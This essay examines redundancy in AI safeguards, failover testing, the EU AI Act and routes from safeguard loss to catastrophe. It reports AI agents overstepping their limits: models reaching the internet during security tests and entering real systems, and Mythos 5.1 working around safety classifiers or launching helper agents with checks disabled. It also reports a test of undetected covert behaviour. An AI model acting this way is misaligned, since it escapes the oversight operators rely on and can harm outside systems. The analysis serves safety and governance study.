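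Bunn's argument is stronger. Sagan's effects are good reasons to check whether an added safeguard helps, but not proof that it won't. The insider effect applies most directly to AI, and an operator can reduce it by giving each safeguard only the access it needs. A check that can block an action but can't approve, edit or start one adds far less danger than a second agent with the same powers as the first.

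### Testing a backup

Bunn proposed running tests to make up for the lack of data. American nuclear plants already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, using equipment similar to laser tag. The guards know when the exercise is happening, which makes it less realistic, but Bunn reports that these exercises have been very good at exposing weaknesses. Bunn also wants people outside the guard force to design the tests, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking.

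In a *failover drill*, engineers switch off an AI product's main safeguard to see whether the backup takes over. *Fault injection* also covers subtler faults, such as slow replies, unreadable verdicts or a classifier that approves everything. A useful drill would measure how many requests went unscreened during the switch, how many harmful test prompts the backup missed, and whether the backup could handle full traffic.

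The 2026 guardrail studies by Yang and Karne did none of this. They measured what checks catch while running, and not whether a product switches between them correctly. Yang's figures do at least indicate what would remain after a successful switch. If a product used rules and an AI judge, losing the judge would let through ten times as many of the actions that should be blocked. If it used two Claude judges, losing one would only double the misses. The pair of judges is slightly better during an outage, but the mixed pair is four times better the rest of the time, which is nearly always. (These figures count sending a case to a person as a catch.)

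It takes many drills to show that a backup is reliable. If failover fails 1% of the time, an operator would need 299 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. That takes almost six years at one drill a week, or about ten months at one a day. The drills also have to resemble real outages, because a backup that takes over perfectly when traffic is light may fail when a surge has brought down the main classifier.

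### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mentions redundancy but doesn't require any particular kind. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans".

Recital 75 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its intended limits. Safety engineers use "fail-safe" in this sense, but OpenAI's Guardrails library uses it differently.

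Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, after an amendment in 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. An ordinary chat assistant is usually in neither group.

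The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also allows the Commission to limit Article 15 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The law's definition of "safety component" includes any part of an AI system meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A guardrail in a medical device could fit that definition and might then have to meet the high-risk rules itself.

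A second copy of a classifier in the same building is technical redundancy, and so is a verified program that can stop an agent by itself. Article 15 doesn't distinguish between them, so a regulator will have to judge whether the system is as resilient as possible. Downer, in *When failure is an option*, argues from aviation that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of how it works in practice. A regulator could reduce the risk of misjudging a system by asking which failures would affect both the main safeguard and its backup, and by requesting the results of the last drill.

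## Could the loss of safeguards cause a catastrophe?

None of the AI failures described so far was a catastrophe, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The argument that losing safeguards could lead to one has five premises:

1. External safeguards are the main obstacle to some dangerous uses or actions.
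2. Those safeguards can stop while the model keeps running.
3. Many of them can stop together.
4. A person or an AI agent can do serious or irreversible harm before they return.
5. No other barrier stops that harm.

Losing safeguards could cause harm in three ways. People could misuse a model while safeguards are down, AI agents could do damage while nobody oversees them, or many essential services could stop at once. The five premises apply to misuse and unsupervised agents. A mass stoppage happens instead when products fail closed, so their models stop when the safeguards do.

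### How far developers rely on external safeguards

Clymer and colleagues distinguish two ways to argue that a model is safe. An *inability argument* is the claim that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A *control argument* is the weaker claim that it couldn't do so given the measures around it, so only this kind of argument creates a safety dependency.

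Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) makes separate safety arguments for new and known chemical or biological weapons. The company judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. For known weapons, it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and releases it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable. If those safeguards failed, only the argument about new weapons would still hold.

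For the closely related Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can get exemptions from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. With all of these safeguards in place, it rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible". This is not an estimate of the risk during an outage. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the underlying model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity posed "a substantial risk of uplift", meaning added help to malicious users. OpenAI also pairs stronger models with stronger safeguards, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date.

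One objection is that developers are being cautious and that the classifiers may withhold little of real use to a weapon-maker. Anthropic calls its treatment of known weapons conservative and admits that it's hard to tell whether a model has crossed the line. Its test results are mixed. Mythos 5.1, which has Fable's weights, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the company's threshold of 0.80. In a test of designing DNA that evades screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biology experts who probed it rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time.

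The evidence therefore supports the premise well as an account of why developers release these models, but less well as a claim about who could build a weapon. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, where Fable performed like a weaker model once its classifiers were on. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards. The model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

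### An eleven-month gap

When a product fails open, its model can keep running without its filter for a few minutes or hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much longer case, which Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

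A flag meant only for internal use caused the loss of safeguards. It switched off the blocking and also the logging of flagged traffic, which might have revealed that the blocking was off. Nobody could review that traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. Failing closed, which means blocking traffic when the guardrail fails, wouldn't have helped, because the system was working as the flag configured it.

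This happened on a platform for paid contractors, not in the public product. It shows that safeguards can be missing for a long time without anyone noticing, but not how common such gaps are. Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought.

It is much less certain that safeguards at many companies could fail together while their models keep running. The overlapping outages of September 2026 took down the models themselves, and the public records don't show whether any safeguard failed separately. Sharing a supplier can produce smaller clusters of failures. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner built all four security tests in which Anthropic's models unexpectedly reached the open internet. An industry-wide loss of safeguards remains conjecture, but a gap in a single product's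 safeguards might be enough for one person to misuse that product.

### How much harm fits into a gap

Suppose that 20 people a year (an invented number) each make one serious attempt to get dangerous help from a product, at random times. A three-hour outage covers 0.034% of a year, so on average 0.007 of those attempts would fall inside it. An eleven-month gap in safeguards would contain about 18. People who keep trying for weeks are more likely to encounter a short outage, but a long silent failure still gives them far more opportunity.

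Getting an answer is also only the start of a biological project. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The trial comes close to directly testing what novices could do if a safeguard were missing for two months.

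Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

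Its models date from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. In a planning exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of specialists in plant disease, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But the participants were trained biologists and only wrote a plan, so the exercise didn't test whether novices could carry one out. Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

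Participants in Hong's trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so a three-hour outage would cover about 2% of their working time. This comparison understates the danger somewhat, because a person can keep the answers after the classifier comes back. It is still evidence against the idea that a novice could turn a short outage into a biological weapon, because the classifier would be working again during later troubleshooting. Nobody has run a comparable trial with late-2026 models, or with skilled people who lack only one piece of knowledge.

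A few hours without safeguards could matter much more for cyberattacks, because they need no laboratory. Fable's underlying model can write working exploits, and an exploit stays useful until the affected software is fixed. Whether one such attack could cause thousands of deaths, rather than an expensive disruption, depends on the target and how well its owners can recover.

### Which other barriers remain

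Trained refusals, the difficulty of laboratory work and the people who investigate misuse all remain during a classifier outage. *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse. Only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, used Fable or Mythos-class models. The report shows that people try to misuse AI and that investigators stop some of them, but it can't include the ones investigators missed.

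Some of these barriers depend on one another. Investigators need records, but in the contractor case the logging had stopped along with the classifiers. Outside vendors were supposed to vet the contractors, but Anthropic found that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a moderately capable attacker.

Even so, Anthropic found no clear misuse. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts, and found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses.

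If none of 50,000 people misused the models, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of misuse below 3 in 50,000 with 95% confidence. In a product with 10 million users, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 600 people misusing the models. The calculation also assumes that Sonnet 5 missed nothing and that contractors resemble the public. The contractors were doing paid work under their own names and presumably didn't know that the filters were off, so the public rate could well be higher.

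### Agents acting without oversight

An agent can delete a database or break into a server in minutes, so a short outage limits what it can do much less than it limits what a person can do in a laboratory. The question is whether an agent would do serious harm without being asked.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) takes the delay in finding them as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were behaving badly.

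Agents also sometimes get around safeguards that have broken. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with those checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but at that rate 10 million completions could still include up to 1,000 of them.

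The known incidents are good evidence that capable agents can cross boundaries when a control fails. It is conjecture that such a failure could cause a catastrophe, because the incidents did limited damage and the agents weren't trying to keep control of what they had reached. A larger disaster would require agents with access to more important systems, and probably many of them making the same mistake before anyone could intervene. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

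Anthropic has since tried to make accidental gaps less likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of agents used inside the company and planned controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### When failing closed causes the harm

Failing closed prevents misuse during a detected outage. If many services rely on the same safeguard, it also stops all of them together:

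| Situation when the safeguard fails | Product fails open | Product fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| A person wants dangerous help | Gets it unless the model refuses | Gets nothing until the safeguard returns |
| An agent is halfway through a job | Continues without oversight | Stops, perhaps at an unsafe point |
| An essential service relies on the model | Continues unscreened | Stops, along with others that use the safeguard |

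In the invented example, a cloud failure stopped all 100 applications if they failed closed. Losing chat assistants would be an inconvenience, but losing applications that direct ambulances, prescribe drugs in hospitals and balance a power grid could kill people, and each service would have less help from the others.

San Francisco's stalled robotaxis are a small example of this, since each car stopped for a sensible reason and together they blocked emergency crews. But the city recovered within a day, and the large cloud outages ended within hours. A stoppage could become a catastrophe only if it outlasted the staff, paper records and manual controls that can replace the AI. The theory of abrupt collapse in interdependent networks doesn't by itself make this likely, because AI safeguards mostly don't depend on the services they protect.

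For now, this route is more speculative than the other two, but the danger grows as essential services give up their manual alternatives. An operator can avoid the dilemma by keeping a way to run the service without the model. For example, if a hospital's doctors can still prescribe without the assistant, the hospital can let it shut down when its safeguards fail.

### Accidents and deliberate disabling

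An accidental loss of a safeguard comes at a time unrelated to anyone's plans, but somebody who disables one deliberately can choose the moment. The estimate that 0.007 attempts a year would fall inside a three-hour gap then no longer applies, because the attempt and the gap have the same cause. Logs and alarms may also fail, since whoever disabled the safeguard may try to hide the loss.

Deliberately disabling a safeguard requires access that most people don't have, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm. But the access isn't always hard to get. According to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a credential for using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could use included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed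 the route the same day. Reliability figures from ordinary outages are of little use in estimating the risk of this kind of loss, so a developer has to assess it separately, starting with who can turn a safeguard off and who would find out.

### Shared weaknesses and the missing probability

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating layers of protection as independent, because failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. They divide the path to disaster into steps, such as an initial failure, its spread, failed intervention and failed recovery, and require separate evidence for each. Blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that path, but they also call for examining other paths and shared vulnerabilities before drawing conclusions about the overall risk. They distinguish catastrophe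 from human extinction or permanent collapse, which would require recovery to fail as well.

Clymer and colleagues include a similar check in their method. A developer first assesses each part of a system separately (one part might be an agent together with the classifier that monitors it), then looks for harm the parts could cause by interacting.

The claims in a safety argument can also share a weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are poor at concealing what they do, and, as thezvi points out, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In one test of covert behaviour, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 22% of attempts when it didn't reason in writing first, and in 13.9% when it did. Anthropic doesn't consider this a significant increase in the threat to its oversight, partly because it has strengthened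 its monitor.

Nobody appears to have published a probability that the loss of AI safeguards will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps would underestimate it if those steps share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the chance of extinction, and the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention is an example of a limit a regulator might set. Anthropic's ratings of "low" are judgements about its models with safeguards in place. Developers could supply part of an estimate by publishing how many answers their models gave while a safeguard was down. The chance that one of those answers would lead to mass harm is much harder to measure, and the novice trial is one of the few relevant experiments.
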